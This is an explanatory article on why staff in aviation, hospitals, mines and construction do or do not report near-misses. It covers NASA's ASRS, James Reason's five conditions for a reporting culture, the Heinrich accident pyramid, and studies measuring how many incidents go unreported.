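# What makes staff report near-misses in safety-critical organizations, and what AI labs would need

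## What is a near-miss, and what is reporting one for?

A near-miss is an event or condition that could have caused harm but did not, because of luck or because a safeguard held. Airlines, hospitals, railways, mines and chemical plants, where an ordinary failure can kill, ask staff to report near-misses so that someone can fix a weakness before it injures anyone. Companies that train the most capable AI models have unexpected events of their own to learn about, and the older industries have had decades to find out what makes staff report them.

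An adverse event, unlike a near-miss, causes harm. A hazard is "a circumstance, agent or action with the potential of causing harm", according to a patient-safety glossary hosted by Hamad Medical Corporation, a hospital group in Qatar.

The book chapter *Motivations for Incident Reporting* reprints a report to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) from a pilot who landed with the wheels up. The pilot had missed the landing-gear light in a busy cockpit, and new noise-cancelling headsets had blocked out the warning horn. Three people then tried the headsets on the ground, and none could hear the horn either. The headset was a hazard, and the wheels-up landing was an adverse event, at least for the aeroplane. If the pilot had spotted the light ten seconds earlier and climbed away, the same hazard would have produced a near-miss.

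The typical near-miss on a hospital ward is a drug error that somebody catches. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), a US non-profit, gives the example in its *Patient Safety Definitions* of a nurse who discovers a dispensing error while preparing to give the drug. If the nurse hands over the wrong drug and the patient recognizes it and refuses, IHI no longer calls this a near-miss, because the error reached the patient. If the patient swallows it and falls ill, it is an adverse event. The National Academies' *Patient Safety* (2004) uses a broader definition that includes the refused drug. It counts any act or omission that could have harmed the patient but did not, whether because of chance, prevention or mitigation. This definition is easier to apply outside healthcare, where there is no patient for an error to reach. But the conflicting definitions leave staff confused. *Fix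 and forget or fix and report* found that the front-line care staff it followed had a poor grasp of what a near-miss was.

In *Reviewing Heinrich*, the safety consultant Fred Manuele (2011) describes a plant where an operation gave off a colourless, odourless and highly toxic gas in an enclosed area. The detection and alarm system had decayed over many years. An internal auditor recommended a new one, but management declined and then cut the maintenance staff by a third. A rule required workers to test for gas before they went in, but supervisors let them skip the test. The detector and the alarm both failed, gas built up, and an employee walked in without testing and died. The death was the adverse event, and any earlier untested entry on a day when the air happened to be clean was a near-miss. If a technician had found the detector dead on such a day, that would also have been a near-miss,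 although no one had been harmed.

### Why collect events in which nobody came to harm

The simplest reason to report near-misses is that they happen more often than accidents. Of 2,200 operating-room nurses in China, 70.5% had seen at least one near-miss in the previous twelve months, and nearly four in five of those had seen more than one, according to *Perceived reporting-system function, reporting barriers, and formal near-miss reporting*. The most common kind was a wrong count of instruments, sponges or needles. A hospital that studied only cases where a sponge was left inside a patient would have far fewer to learn from, and one unusual case could easily mislead it. With many cases, an analyst can start to see which kinds of failure recur.

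A near-miss can also show which safeguard held, which investigators may not learn from an accident. When a nurse catches a dispensing error, the hospital learns that the pharmacy's check missed it and the nurse's check stopped it. If that happens every week, the hospital is relying heavily on the nurse's check to catch the pharmacy's errors, which is useful to know before anyone cuts the time allowed for it.

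After a near-miss, the witnesses are also alive to explain what happened. The pilot with the new headset could describe what the cockpit was like and why the horn went unheard, which investigators would have struggled to work out from wreckage.

Near-misses are also cheap to study. *Motivations for Incident Reporting* quotes the patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape, who put the cost of the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) at about $3 million a year for some 30,000 reports, or $100 each. That figure is now decades old.

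Even so, a report is one person's account, not a finding. The headset pilot recommended taking off one earpiece for landing. A British pilot complained about that same habit to CHIRP, the UK's counterpart to ASRS, because crew members with one ear on the radio and the other on the cockpit kept having to ask each other to repeat things. CHIRP answered that headset use should depend on how noisy the flight deck is. Both pilots had described a real problem, but neither had described all of it. The first pilot's remedy also left the main fault unfixed, which was that the headset was unfit for a cockpit.

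### The accident pyramid

For most of a century, safety managers had a more ambitious argument for collecting small events. In 1931 H. W. Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, estimated that in a group of 330 accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. Frank Bird took up the idea in the 1960s with a sample that *Quality indicators for ICU* puts at 1,753,498 accident reports, and found 10 minor injuries, 30 cases of property damage and 600 incidents with no visible damage for every serious injury. These numbers, often drawn as a triangle or pyramid, suggested that the ratio between small and large events is fixed and that both have the same causes. If both are true, an organization can prevent deaths by reducing the number of cuts and slips.

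Heinrich's numbers are poorly supported. Manuele tried to trace the research behind them and could not, and a man who co-authored the posthumous fifth edition told him he had only the earlier editions to work from. The description of the 330 accidents also changed between editions, with no new data to explain the changes. They "all have the same cause" in the first, are "similar" in the second, and are "of the same kind and involving the same person" in the third. Manuele applies the third edition's wording to a construction worker who backs into an unguarded opening on the tenth floor. The ratio would implausibly give that worker ten chances in eleven of being unhurt.

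People have also misread Heinrich's terms. By "major injury" he meant any case that went to an insurer or the state compensation commissioner, which included most injuries beyond first aid. Speakers at safety meetings have described his 29 minor injuries as serious and his single major injury as a death, and even *Motivations for Incident Reporting* lists the middle tier as major injuries.

Minor events outnumber grave ones, and *Serious work accidents and their causes* (2015) finds some form of pyramid in the EU's accident statistics, but the recorded ratio is not fixed. On US railways between 1997 and 2000, direct employees suffered 119 deaths and 33,738 injuries, or about one to 284. Contractors suffered 31 deaths and 1,466 injuries, or about one to 47 (the chapter that supplies these counts prints 77, which does not follow from them). Contractors may do more dangerous work or may leave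 small injuries unreported, and the counts cannot show which. In medicine, *Understanding nurses’ experiences with near‐miss error reporting omissions in large hospitals* cites an estimate of about 7,700 near-misses for each serious accident. Yet in *Detecting Patient Safety Errors by Characterizing Incidents Reported by Medical Imaging Staff*, near-misses made up only 26.3% of the reports, perhaps because staff notice harm more easily and think it more worth reporting.

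A more important objection for near-miss reporting is that minor injuries and deaths may have different causes, so reducing one need not reduce the other. US insurance claims seem to fit this. Manuele reports that between 1999 and 2003, claims worth more than $50,000 fell only about a fifth as much as claims worth less than $2,000. Michael Taubitz encountered the same problem in the late 1980s, when he was global safety director of General Motors. In Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*, he said that the exposures behind the company's deaths had nothing to do with its sprains and strains, and that senior managers' faith in the triangle was "a huge barrier" to saying so.

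Mining offers the most detailed comparison. *Heinrich Revisited* (Moore, Yorio and colleagues, 2020) tabulates the causes of each class of event at 27,466 US mines from 2000 to 2012. Roof falls accounted for 73% of near-misses and 9% of deaths. Powered haulage (trucks, conveyors and similar equipment) was the most common cause of death, accounting for 29% of deaths but less than 0.5% of near-misses. Some of the gap comes from federal rules, which require mines to report an unplanned roof fall even if it hurts nobody but have no category for a truck that nearly runs somebody over (Yorio and Moore, 2018, *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*).

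Yet the near-misses in that file did predict deaths. Each additional near-miss in a year was associated with an 8% higher probability of a fatal event at the same mine the next year, or 2% once Moore and colleagues controlled for hours worked. The effect is small compared with that of a permanently disabling injury (a 37% increase, with the same control), but it stayed statistically significant, while the effects of lost-time and lesser injuries did not. This does not prove that fixing a near-miss prevents a death, since badly run mines tend to have more of both. In another analysis by Yorio, fatal events were also associated with more reported near-misses afterwards.

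Other evidence on shared causes is mixed. Linda Bellamy found that fatal and serious non-fatal accidents in the Netherlands had the same causes when the hazard was the same, though in different proportions. Ventilation failure was a factor in 36% of fatal explosions and 13% of non-fatal ones. In a doctoral thesis at Nottingham, Woodier leaves open whether causes are shared in health care.

The most useful result for designing a reporting system comes from construction. *The Things That Hurt People Are Not the Same as the Things That Kill People* (Bayona and colleagues, 2024) compared three groups of cases: serious injuries and deaths, low-severity injuries, and near-misses with the potential to be serious. These near-misses exposed someone to more than 1,500 joules of energy with no direct control in place. A direct control is a safeguard that works even if a person makes a mistake. *Balanced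 approach to serious injury and fatality prevention* (Bayona, Hallowell and colleagues, 2026) gives falls from more than four feet and suspended loads as examples of hazards that can reach that energy level. Experts who did not know how each case had ended judged whether any of seven suspected factors was present. The low-severity injuries differed from the other two groups on two factors, missing direct controls and a work plan that was absent or not followed. The serious injuries and the potentially serious near-misses did not differ on any of the seven.

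One of those results is partly built in, because a near-miss could enter the study only if a direct control was missing. The result about the work plan was not built in this way, nor was the finding that real deaths and serious injuries shared the pattern. Failing to find a difference is also weaker evidence than showing that there is none. Still, the part of the pyramid that holds up is roughly that a near-miss that could have killed someone is likely to carry information about how people get killed, while a large number of trivial ones may not. EHS Today's *New Campbell Institute Report Reinvents Safety Triangle* reported that the Campbell Institute, an American workplace-safety body, had redrawn the triangle to make the same distinction, singling out incidents with serious potential instead of treating every minor one as a possible death.

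### Four places a report can go

The technician who finds the dead gas detector can file an internal near-miss report with the plant's own safety office. The office can send somebody to fix the detector the same afternoon, but the weakness of reporting internally is that the office works for the managers who decide the technician's pay.

The law requires companies to report some events. US mines must file a form with the Mine Safety and Health Administration for a fire that burns for more than 30 minutes, an entrapment of 30 minutes or more, a failure of hoisting equipment and several other events, whether or not anyone was hurt. Mandatory reports of this kind go to a regulator with its own powers. They work best when the trigger is definite, such as a fire lasting more than 30 minutes, and they miss events the rule-makers did not think to list.

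Independent confidential schemes take reports from staff across a whole industry. ASRS and CHIRP do this for aviation, and CIRAS began doing it for Scottish railways. The people who run the scheme know who sent each report but keep the name from others, including the employer. Much of what they receive would never trigger a mandatory report. One train driver told CIRAS that when a signaller asked for a test stop to check for slippery rails, the driver made it at reduced speed, so the test could not show how the train would brake in normal running. People also turn to these schemes when reporting a problem internally hasn't worked. The British pilot who wrote to CHIRP about headsets had already raised the matter several times with the airline's training and safety departments.

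Whistleblowing means disclosing suspected wrongdoing, often outside the line of command or outside the organization. An employee of the gas plant would have been blowing the whistle by telling a government inspector that management had refused to replace the alarm and then cut the people who repaired it. That employee would be accusing someone, which the technician with the dead detector doesn't need to do. A good near-miss report is quite often about the reporter's own mistake. The two kinds of report need different processes, and a company that offers only a whistleblowing line gives its staff no obvious place to report an honest mistake.

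Much of the thinking about how to get such reports comes from the British psychologist James Reason. His *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997) traced disasters to weaknesses, such as poor design or gaps in supervision, that can go unnoticed for years until they combine with somebody's error. Reason said that an organization that stays aware of these weaknesses has an informed culture. One part of an informed culture is a reporting culture, in which people are willing to report their own errors and near-misses, and he gave five conditions for creating one.

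## What are Reason's five conditions for staff to report?

In the chapter *Engineering a Safety Culture*, Reason (1997) began with why a sensible person might not report. Reporting is extra work, staff may doubt that managers will act on a report, and some would rather forget the incident. Above all, they worry about getting themselves or a colleague into trouble. Some schemes still received thousands of reports a year, and Reason looked at how two of them did it: ASRS and the British Airways Safety Information System (BASIS), which the airline ran for its own staff. He relied heavily on Sheryl Chappell of NASA and Captain Mike O'Leary of British Airways, who had helped to design and manage these schemes, and quoted repeatedly from their 1996 article.

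From the two schemes he drew five factors that, in his view, determine how many reports come in and how good they are:

- indemnity against disciplinary proceedings, as far as is practicable
- confidentiality, or the removal of identifying details from reports
- separation of the people who collect and analyse reports from those who can discipline staff
- feedback to the people who report, which should be rapid, useful, accessible and intelligible
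- ease of making the report

A manager can set up all five conditions. Reason thought organizations should start with practices like these because they are much easier to change than what staff value.

### Trust and motive

Reason grouped indemnity, confidentiality and separation because all three build trust. O'Leary and Chappell had argued that people who don't trust a scheme will either send nothing or gloss over their own errors, which are often what an analyst most needs to know about. They also warned that disciplining a single reporter could stop useful reports, even in a scheme that had run well for years.

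Reason thought a blanket amnesty would be unjust, and that staff would not find it credible, because a few unsafe acts, such as sabotage, deserve punishment. British Airways told its crews that it would not normally discipline anyone over a reported incident, unless the person had taken a risk that no reasonably prudent employee with the same training and experience would have taken. To decide whether someone deserves blame, Reason recommended Neil Johnston's test, which is to imagine somebody else with comparable qualifications and experience in the same position. If that person would probably have done the same thing, blaming the individual achieves nothing and hides the fault in the system.

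O'Leary and Chappell preferred to take a reporter's name and remove it later, rather than collect anonymous reports. An analyst cannot phone an anonymous reporter to ask a question, and managers may dismiss the report as the work of a troublemaker. In a small company, anonymity is also almost impossible to guarantee. In a national scheme, protecting the reporter's identity means removing the date, time, flight number and airline as well as the name.

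The best way to provide separation is to send reports to an outside body with no authority over the people who report. Where a company runs its own scheme, Reason wanted staff to see the department that receives reports as completely independent of operational managers. British Airways tried to achieve this with a confidential questionnaire about the human side of incidents, introduced in 1992. On the front page, the head of Safety Services promised that only that unit would see the answers and that it would destroy each form after processing the data. The airline received 550 usable responses in the first year.

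Feedback and ease give people a motive to report. Reason thought that, apart from a lack of trust, few things would stifle reporting more than the impression that nothing comes of it. Ease depends partly on the form's length, but a very short form may leave out what the analyst needs. British Airways' first questionnaire had yes/no questions that relied on a technical distinction between slips, lapses and mistakes, which many pilots did not understand. Several also complained about its negative tone. In 1995 the airline replaced it with open questions in ordinary language, which moved much of the work from the pilots to the analysts.

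Reason based the five conditions on two aviation schemes that he judged successful, without comparing those schemes with ones that had failed. The conditions are therefore best treated as a well-informed hypothesis.

### The reporter's calculation

Reason gave no formula, but his account fits a simple one. A person reports when:

expected good of the report > effort + (chance of punishment × cost of punishment)

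Suppose a pilot misreads a confusing chart, starts to descend too early and corrects the mistake in time. We can measure the benefits and drawbacks of reporting in minutes of her time, using invented numbers. She would give up 600 minutes to get the chart fixed, and she thinks a report has a 10% chance of achieving that, so the expected benefit is 60 minutes. The form takes 40 minutes. She would give up 6,000 minutes to avoid a suspension, and she thinks reporting has a 2% chance of leading to one, so the expected loss is 120 minutes. The form and the risk of suspension total 160 minutes, more than the expected benefit, so she stays quiet.

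| What changes | Expected good | Effort | Chance × cost of punishment | Does she report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 40 | 2% × 6,000 = 120 | No (60 < 160) |
| Ease: the form takes half as long | 60 | 20 | 120 | No (60 < 140) |
| Feedback: she learns that reports get charts fixed, and raises her estimate from 10% to 25% | 150 | 40 | 120 | No (150 < 160) |
| Indemnity: the worst outcome is a note on her record, which she would give up 1,500 minutes to avoid | 60 | 40 | 2% × 1,500 = 30 | No (60 < 70) |
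| Confidentiality and separation: the chance of punishment falls to 0.5% | 60 | 40 | 0.5% × 6,000 = 30 | No (60 < 70) |
| Indemnity and ease | 60 | 20 | 30 | Yes (60 > 50) |
| All five conditions | 150 | 20 | 0.5% × 1,500 = 7.5 | Yes (150 > 27.5) |

Indemnity mainly makes punishment less severe, while confidentiality and separation make it less likely. Feedback raises the good the pilot expects her report to do, and ease of reporting reduces the effort. With these numbers, no single change is enough to persuade her to report, but that depends on how frightened she is to begin with. If she had put the chance of suspension at 0.5%, the shorter form alone would have persuaded her. If she were sure that nobody would read the report, she would have no reason to send it, however safe and easy that was.

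The pilot's decision depends on her own estimate of each term. If she hears that the airline has suspended a colleague after a report, her estimate of the risk may rise from 0.5% back to 2%, even though the rules haven't changed. Every other pilot who hears the story may make the same adjustment, which is why O'Leary and Chappell worried so much about a single case.

The pilot also bears all the effort and risk of reporting, while most of the benefit goes to other crews who will use the same chart, so an airline that relies on her goodwill is asking her to do them a favour.

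The five conditions only apply once someone recognizes that there is something to report. Reason described a Swedish study, mainly of accidents to individual workers, in which a new reporting scheme brought in more suggestions from staff but did not significantly reduce the accident rate. In a follow-up, participants were trained to recognize and interpret incidents. Injuries then became 56% less severe, although accidents were no less frequent. Reason concluded that staff need to be very clear about what counts as an incident, but he did not add this to his five conditions.

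### The warning that never reached TWA

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop while approaching Dulles airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an air traffic control clearance and descended to 1,800 feet too early. Investigators found that another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach six weeks earlier, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). According to *Early Warning*, that crew was flying in good weather and could see the mountain, whereas the TWA crew was in cloud.

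United, the airline that had the near-miss, warned its own pilots. NASA's accounts differ on whether the news went further. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, it stayed within the company, but Connell (2017), then director of ASRS, said that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, had also received it. It did not reach TWA in either account. United's internal reporting had worked, in that its crews knew about the trap, but the warning had no route to pilots at other airlines.

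In May 1975 the FAA set up its own reporting scheme. Reynard described its terms about twenty years later, when he was director of ASRS, in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*. The FAA offered a limited waiver of discipline to people who reported incidents promptly, and to others involved in the same incident. The waiver did not cover crimes, accidents, reckless operation, wilful misconduct or gross negligence. The FAA also promised not to use the information against the person who supplied it.

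The FAA was already offering indemnity, but it also punished pilots for breaking the rules, and people in aviation had misgivings about reporting their own errors to it. The FAA therefore asked NASA, a research agency with no power to discipline pilots, to redesign the scheme and take it over. According to the aviation magazine FLYING, a memorandum naming NASA as the go-between existed by August 1975, three months after the FAA's scheme began. ASRS opened on 15 April 1976, and the FAA has funded it ever since.

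Of the changes in Reason's two cases, NASA's takeover of the reporting program from the FAA comes closest to testing separation, because the FAA offered a waiver both before and after it. It is not a clean test, since NASA also took over removing names, and Reynard gave no count of the reports that the FAA's version received.

### What the FAA promises

Reynard distinguished two kinds of protection in ASRS. Under "use immunity", the FAA may not use a report, or anything derived from it, to punish anyone. The FAA wrote this into a regulation in 1979, and it has also agreed not to ask NASA who sent a report or whom the report names. Under "transactional immunity", the FAA waives the penalty when it learns of the violation another way, such as from a controller's complaint. Reynard thought use immunity was essential, but that a reporting scheme could conceivably succeed without transactional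 immunity.

The waiver comes with conditions, which NASA reproduces from the FAA's circular. The FAA may still make a finding that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if:

- the violation was inadvertent and not deliberate;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident, or a lack of qualification or competence;
- the FAA has not found the person to have committed a violation in the previous five years; and
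- the person can prove that he or she sent NASA a written report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when he or she became aware of it or should have done.

A pilot who deliberately cut a corner can still report it in confidence, and the FAA cannot use the report. But the FAA will not waive the penalty if it finds out independently. To get a waiver, people must prove that they filed a report themselves, so a captain's report does not cover the co-pilot. The FAA's 1975 scheme, by contrast, covered other people involved in the incident. The current terms bind only the FAA, so an employer that learns of the incident another way can still discipline the pilot under its own rules.

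Reports of accidents and crimes get neither protection. In Reynard's time an attorney read the reports and forwarded those about accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board and those about crimes to the Justice Department, with the names attached. ASRS then told the reporter what had happened to the report. It could not lawfully withhold information about accidents or crimes, but forwarding it leaves anyone who misjudges whether an event was an accident with less protection than they expected.

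The waiver has been contentious from the start. It was more lenient until July 1979, and Reynard believed that keeping the broader version would eventually have ended both the waiver and the programme, because the FAA also had to enforce its rules.

Besides making reporting safe, a waiver of this kind gives a pilot who has broken a rule a selfish reason to report. Suppose a controller noticed the invented pilot's early descent, so there is a 10% chance the FAA will find out even if she says nothing. Without a report, her expected loss is 10% of 6,000 minutes, or 600. With one, the worst outcome is the note on her record, and her expected loss falls to 150. Filing saves her an expected 450 minutes, much more than the 160 that held her back, even if she doesn't care whether anyone fixes the chart.

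### From a report to an alert

According to PolicyRisk's *Pilots' safety whispers get NASA form refresh*, NASA estimates that a report takes about 30 minutes to write. Most pilots can send one online, and the official paper form is pre-addressed and postage-paid. Two analysts, usually experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics, screen each report within five working days. An analyst may phone the reporter if something is unclear, which is possible only because the form includes the reporter's name.

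The reporter's name is on a strip at the top of the form. ASRS date-stamps the strip and posts it back to the reporter, who needs it to prove to the FAA that the report was on time. Analysts also remove the names of people and companies from the text, and ASRS then destroys the original. In Reynard's day, ASRS sent the strip back with a thank-you letter, two blank forms and the latest issue of its monthly newsletter, *Callback*. He thought few things were as frustrating as volunteering a personal account to a government body that had asked for it and hearing nothing back.

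When a report describes a continuing hazard, ASRS sends an alert to whoever can fix it. ASRS cannot order a repair, so it depends on other organizations to respond. In its first quarter it sent 130 alert bulletins and received responses to 108, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*. Reason gave a response rate of 65% for 1994, though that figure also covers less urgent notices.

Some of the repairs are small and specific. After an alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to repaint and enlarge an X marking pavement closed to aircraft, and to move it closer to the runway edge. In another case that year, the FAA found that two of its charts showed different directions for a holding pattern (the loop that aircraft fly while they wait) and began correcting them.

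By April 2026 ASRS had received more than 2.3 million reports and sent more than 8,150 alerts, or roughly one alert for every 280 reports. Most people who report will therefore never see an alert that they prompted. They have to judge from what happens to other people's reports whether reporting is useful, and *Callback* regularly publishes examples. By NASA's count, its articles are now read more than 1.5 million times a year.

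Reports to ASRS grew from about 400 a month at the outset to more than 30,000 in all of 1995 and 106,087 in 2023. NASA says it now usually receives more than 10,000 a month, and ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025), from a safety body for charter airlines, gives a monthly average of 11,000 for early 2025. In February 2026, the latest month with a published breakdown, ASRS received 8,846 reports, including 4,695 from airline and air-taxi pilots, 1,418 from private and other general-aviation pilots, 1,302 from flight attendants, 266 from air traffic controllers and 260 from mechanics.

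### What ASRS cannot show

Pilots sent more than twenty times as many reports that month as mechanics did, but this doesn't show that they made twenty times as many errors. There may be many more pilots than mechanics, and pilots may know the scheme better or have more to gain from the waiver. To compare the two groups, an analyst would need a denominator, such as the number of errors each group made or at least the hours it worked. ASRS has no such figure because it only receives reports that people choose to send.

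Comparisons over time have the same problem. Reports fell 39%, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, but airlines flew far less in 2020 because of the pandemic, so the drop is very weak evidence of whether each flight was safer. An increase can also be hard to interpret. SKYbrary's *National Confidential Reporting Schemes* (2025) notes that heavy use of a confidential scheme may point to a poor safety culture in the organization.

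The FAA advises against using ASRS data to work out distributions or trends. Some people have never heard of the scheme, and others may report only what seems serious to them. The waiver also skews the sample, since some people report to limit the consequences of breaking a rule, though the FAA thinks this has become less common.

Individual reports are also unverified. ASRS analysts may telephone the reporter, but Reynard noted that they may not contact anyone else to check the story. The FAA notes that even senior pilots' estimates of how far their aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the distances on the flight data recorder.

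None of this matters much for finding out that a chart is confusing, because one good report can be enough to get somebody to look at it. ASRS is also unusually good at getting people to explain their own mistakes, which an accident investigator would struggle to do with a crew that has lawyers. Reynard wrote that human errors appeared in more than 70% of the 297,000 reports ASRS had received by then, and that most reporters admitted theirs frankly.

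Nobody can say how many accidents ASRS has prevented, a number NASA calls "unknowable". Reynard thought it reasonable to claim that the scheme had saved lives, but conceded that nobody can document an event that did not happen. The repainted X at Los Angeles is evidence that a report led to a repair, but nobody can tell whether a pilot would otherwise have taxied onto that pavement.

British Airways partly solved the problem of the missing denominator by scanning the flight data recorder from every flight for events outside safe limits, so it could detect them even if nobody reported them. When an event looked serious enough, a pilots' union representative discussed it with the crew and kept their names from management. The recorder could show that an aircraft had descended too early, but the airline still had to ask the crew why.

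## How many events go unreported in hospitals and industry?

British Airways could set its pilots' reports against the flight data recorder. A hospital ward or a building site has no such recorder, so researchers who want to know how much goes unreported there have to count the events some other way, then see how many also appear in the official log. The calculation is simple:

share unreported = 1 − (events found that are also in the log ÷ events found)

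If reviewers find 100 events in patients' records and the hospital has reports of 20 of them, 80% went unreported.

The hard part of estimating underreporting is finding the events. Reviewers can read patients' records after discharge, either in full or by searching for "triggers", which are clues such as an order for an antidote. Observers can watch a ward. Staff can keep diaries or answer confidential surveys about what they have seen or suffered. In industry, researchers can also use insurance claims. These methods find different events, so two estimates of underreporting can differ widely even where staff behave the same way.

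### Checking reports against patients' records

*Sensitivity of routine system for reporting patient safety incidents in an NHS hospital* (Sari, Sheldon and colleagues, 2007) took its independent count from the case notes of 1,006 admissions to a large English hospital in early 2004. Five nurses screened the notes against 18 criteria, such as an unplanned return to the operating theatre or an unexpected death. Three doctors then judged the cases that met at least one. The researchers also searched the hospital's reporting system for incidents involving the same patients. They counted any unintended event in a patient's care that caused or could have caused harm, so their incidents included some near-misses.

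The notes contained 303 incidents and the reporting system 54, with 33 in both. Staff had therefore reported 17% of the 324 separate incidents. Among the incidents in the notes, they had reported 27 of the 167 harmless ones (16%) but only 6 of the 136 that hurt someone (4%). Leaving out infections, which hospitals often log elsewhere, did not raise the reporting rate for harmful incidents.

The notes were incomplete too, since 21 incidents appeared only in the reports. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake from two incomplete catches, and the same method can estimate the total number of incidents. The notes contained 33 of the 54 reported incidents, or 61%. If they also contained 61% of all incidents, the true total was about 303 ÷ 0.61, or 496, and staff had reported 11% of them. Sari and colleagues did not make this calculation, and it assumes that an incident's chance of being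 in the notes is unrelated to its chance of being in a report. That assumption is doubtful because trivial incidents are probably less likely to appear in either, in which case 496 is too low and staff reported less than 11%.

This was one hospital, but it sent more reports to the national system than most, so it is unlikely to be unusually bad at reporting.

The gap was wider still in three large American hospitals, all with well-established safety programmes. Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011), in *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater*, compared three ways of finding harm in the records of 795 patients. Reviewers trained to use the Global Trigger Tool searched each chart for clues, such as an abnormal laboratory result or an order to stop a drug, and investigated whether an adverse event had caused each one. A physician checked their conclusions.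 This method found 354 adverse events, an automated search of discharge codes found 35, and the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems contained four. The reviewers found four deaths, none of which appeared in the voluntary reports.

At one of the hospitals, a local team also reviewed everything on file about the sampled patients. Measured against that review, the trigger tool identified 94.9% of the patients who had suffered an adverse event, while the voluntary reporting system identified none.

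Classen and colleagues counted any unintended physical injury from medical care that needed further monitoring or treatment, whether or not anyone could have prevented it, so the 99% that went unreported is not a measure of how many mistakes staff hid. A nurse who sees a patient react badly to a correctly prescribed drug may treat the reaction and never think of it as something to report. The study shows that a hospital relying on voluntary reports would miss almost all the harm its patients suffer, but chart review cannot show how many errors staff knew about and kept to themselves.

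### From 302 events to 40 reports

The best national figures come from the Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG), which audits federal health programmes. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (HHS OIG, 2012) started from a random sample of patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older Americans, who left hospital in October 2008. Nurses and medical coders screened the records, and physicians then reviewed suspicious cases for harm. HHS OIG described each event to the hospital in writing and asked whether any of its incident reporting systems had recorded it.

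| Step | Number |
|---|---|
| Patients in the sample | 780 |
| Cases that went to physicians for review | 420 |
| Harm events that physicians found | 302 |
| Events that hospitals answered questions about | 293 |
| Events in a hospital's incident reporting system | 40 |
| Events in no such system | 253 |

Of the 293 events, 40 were in the hospitals' reporting systems, or 14%, so 86% went unreported. The nine events that hospitals did not answer for make little difference. The share would be 16% (49 out of 302) if all nine had been reported and 13% if none had. A larger uncertainty is that hospitals were answering two years later. Some may have lost a report or withheld one for fear of a lawsuit, which would make 14% too low.

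Reporting also varied widely by type of event. Staff had reported every patient fall in the sample, but only 1 of 17 events involving catheters and 2 of the 18 events that killed or permanently disabled someone.

Hospital administrators then explained why each missing event had gone unreported. They thought that for 62% of all the events, staff had probably not seen anything reportable. Another 25% were of a kind that staff usually did report. If staff had reported all of these, the share in the systems would have risen from 14% to 38%, according to HHS OIG. If the administrators were right, the systems would have missed most of the harm even if staff had reported everything they recognized as reportable. However, the administrators were guessing at other people's reasons, and it is more comfortable for a hospital to say that its staff were unaware of a problem than that they kept quiet about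 it.

HHS OIG repeated the exercise for patients who left hospital in October 2018. According to its *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025), reviewers found 299 harm events, and hospitals responded about 266 of them. Of those 266, 94 (35%) were in the hospitals' systems and 49% were not. For the remaining 16%, the answer was unclear, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. The true share in the systems could therefore be anywhere from 35% to 51%.

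The fall in missed events from 86% to 49% doesn't show that staff now report more, though HHS OIG takes it as a sign of improvement and may well be right. The 2025 count included events that a hospital had picked up through "other surveillance systems" as well as through incident reports. Hospitals had most often flagged the 94 events through medical record reviews (54%) or real-time patient monitoring (40%). A hospital that installs an automatic sepsis alert will record more harm even if staff file no more reports. The 2012 count wasn't limited to incident reports either, since HHS OIG accepted infection logs as evidence that a hospital had recorded an event.

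Older and newer figures are both still in circulation. The Betsy Lehman Center (2025), a Massachusetts state agency for patient safety, says that hospitals miss more than 85% of the harm to their own patients. That is close to the national figure for 2008 and far above the one for 2018. A report that quotes such a figure should state which events it covers and whether events detected by a computer count as caught by the hospital.

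Hospitals also fail to report events they know about to outside bodies. Federal or state rules required them to report 15 of the 94 events in their systems, and they reported five of those. Some staff had wrongly concluded that an infection did not meet the reporting criteria. In other cases, nobody at the hospital could say whether a report had gone out, including one in which a patient died after a five-day delay in surgery. Nursing homes failed to report 43% of the falls that seriously injured a Medicare resident and put them in hospital, according to a September 2025 report listed in HHS OIG's *Adverse Events*.

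### Injuries at work

Industrial injuries can also go unrecorded, either because the worker doesn't tell the employer or because the employer doesn't enter the injury in the log that US law requires most larger companies to keep.

Pransky and colleagues (1999) asked industrial workers about the previous year. Fewer than 5% had officially reported a work-related injury or illness, but more than 85% said they had had work-related symptoms, and 30% had lost time from work or needed restricted duties because of them. Even if everyone who made an official report was in that 30%, at least five in six of the people whose work was affected had reported nothing. The symptoms were self-reported, and a sore back can have causes outside work, so the 85% is a much weaker basis for estimating underreporting than the 30%.

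Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti (2008) looked for the second gap in construction. They compared the injuries in companies' official logs with those in insurance records, and surveyed employees about safety climate, meaning how seriously workers think their company takes safety. Companies with a poor climate had failed to log 81% of the injuries they should have, compared with 47% at companies with a good climate. At those rates, if two companies each had 100 injuries to log, the one with the poor climate would log 19 and the other 53, so the company with the poor climate would look almost three times as safe.

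Even the better companies missed nearly half of their injuries, so it is hard to treat any official injury rate in construction as a full count. An earlier comparison by Glazner, Borgerding, Lowery and colleagues also suggests underreporting. Among the 433 companies that built Denver International Airport, the injury rate based on compensation claims was twice the official rate for construction in that area. This evidence is weaker because the airport may have been more dangerous than the average site, whereas Probst and her co-authors compared two records of the same companies.

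Compensation claims are also incomplete. A worker who treats a cut at home, or who doesn't file a claim for fear of losing the next contract, appears in neither record, so the real gap is probably wider than these studies found.

### What nurses intend and what they do

Surveys take much less work than reading charts, and they make reporting look better, particularly if they ask about intentions. *Experiences and Perceptions of Registered Nurses Who Work in Acute Care Regarding Incident Reporting* (Smit and Peddle, 2025) reviewed 16 studies of hospital nurses from 2019 to 2024. In one, 68% of nurses agreed they would report errors, and 84% said they would not hide one out of self-interest. In another, 80% had a positive view of reporting.

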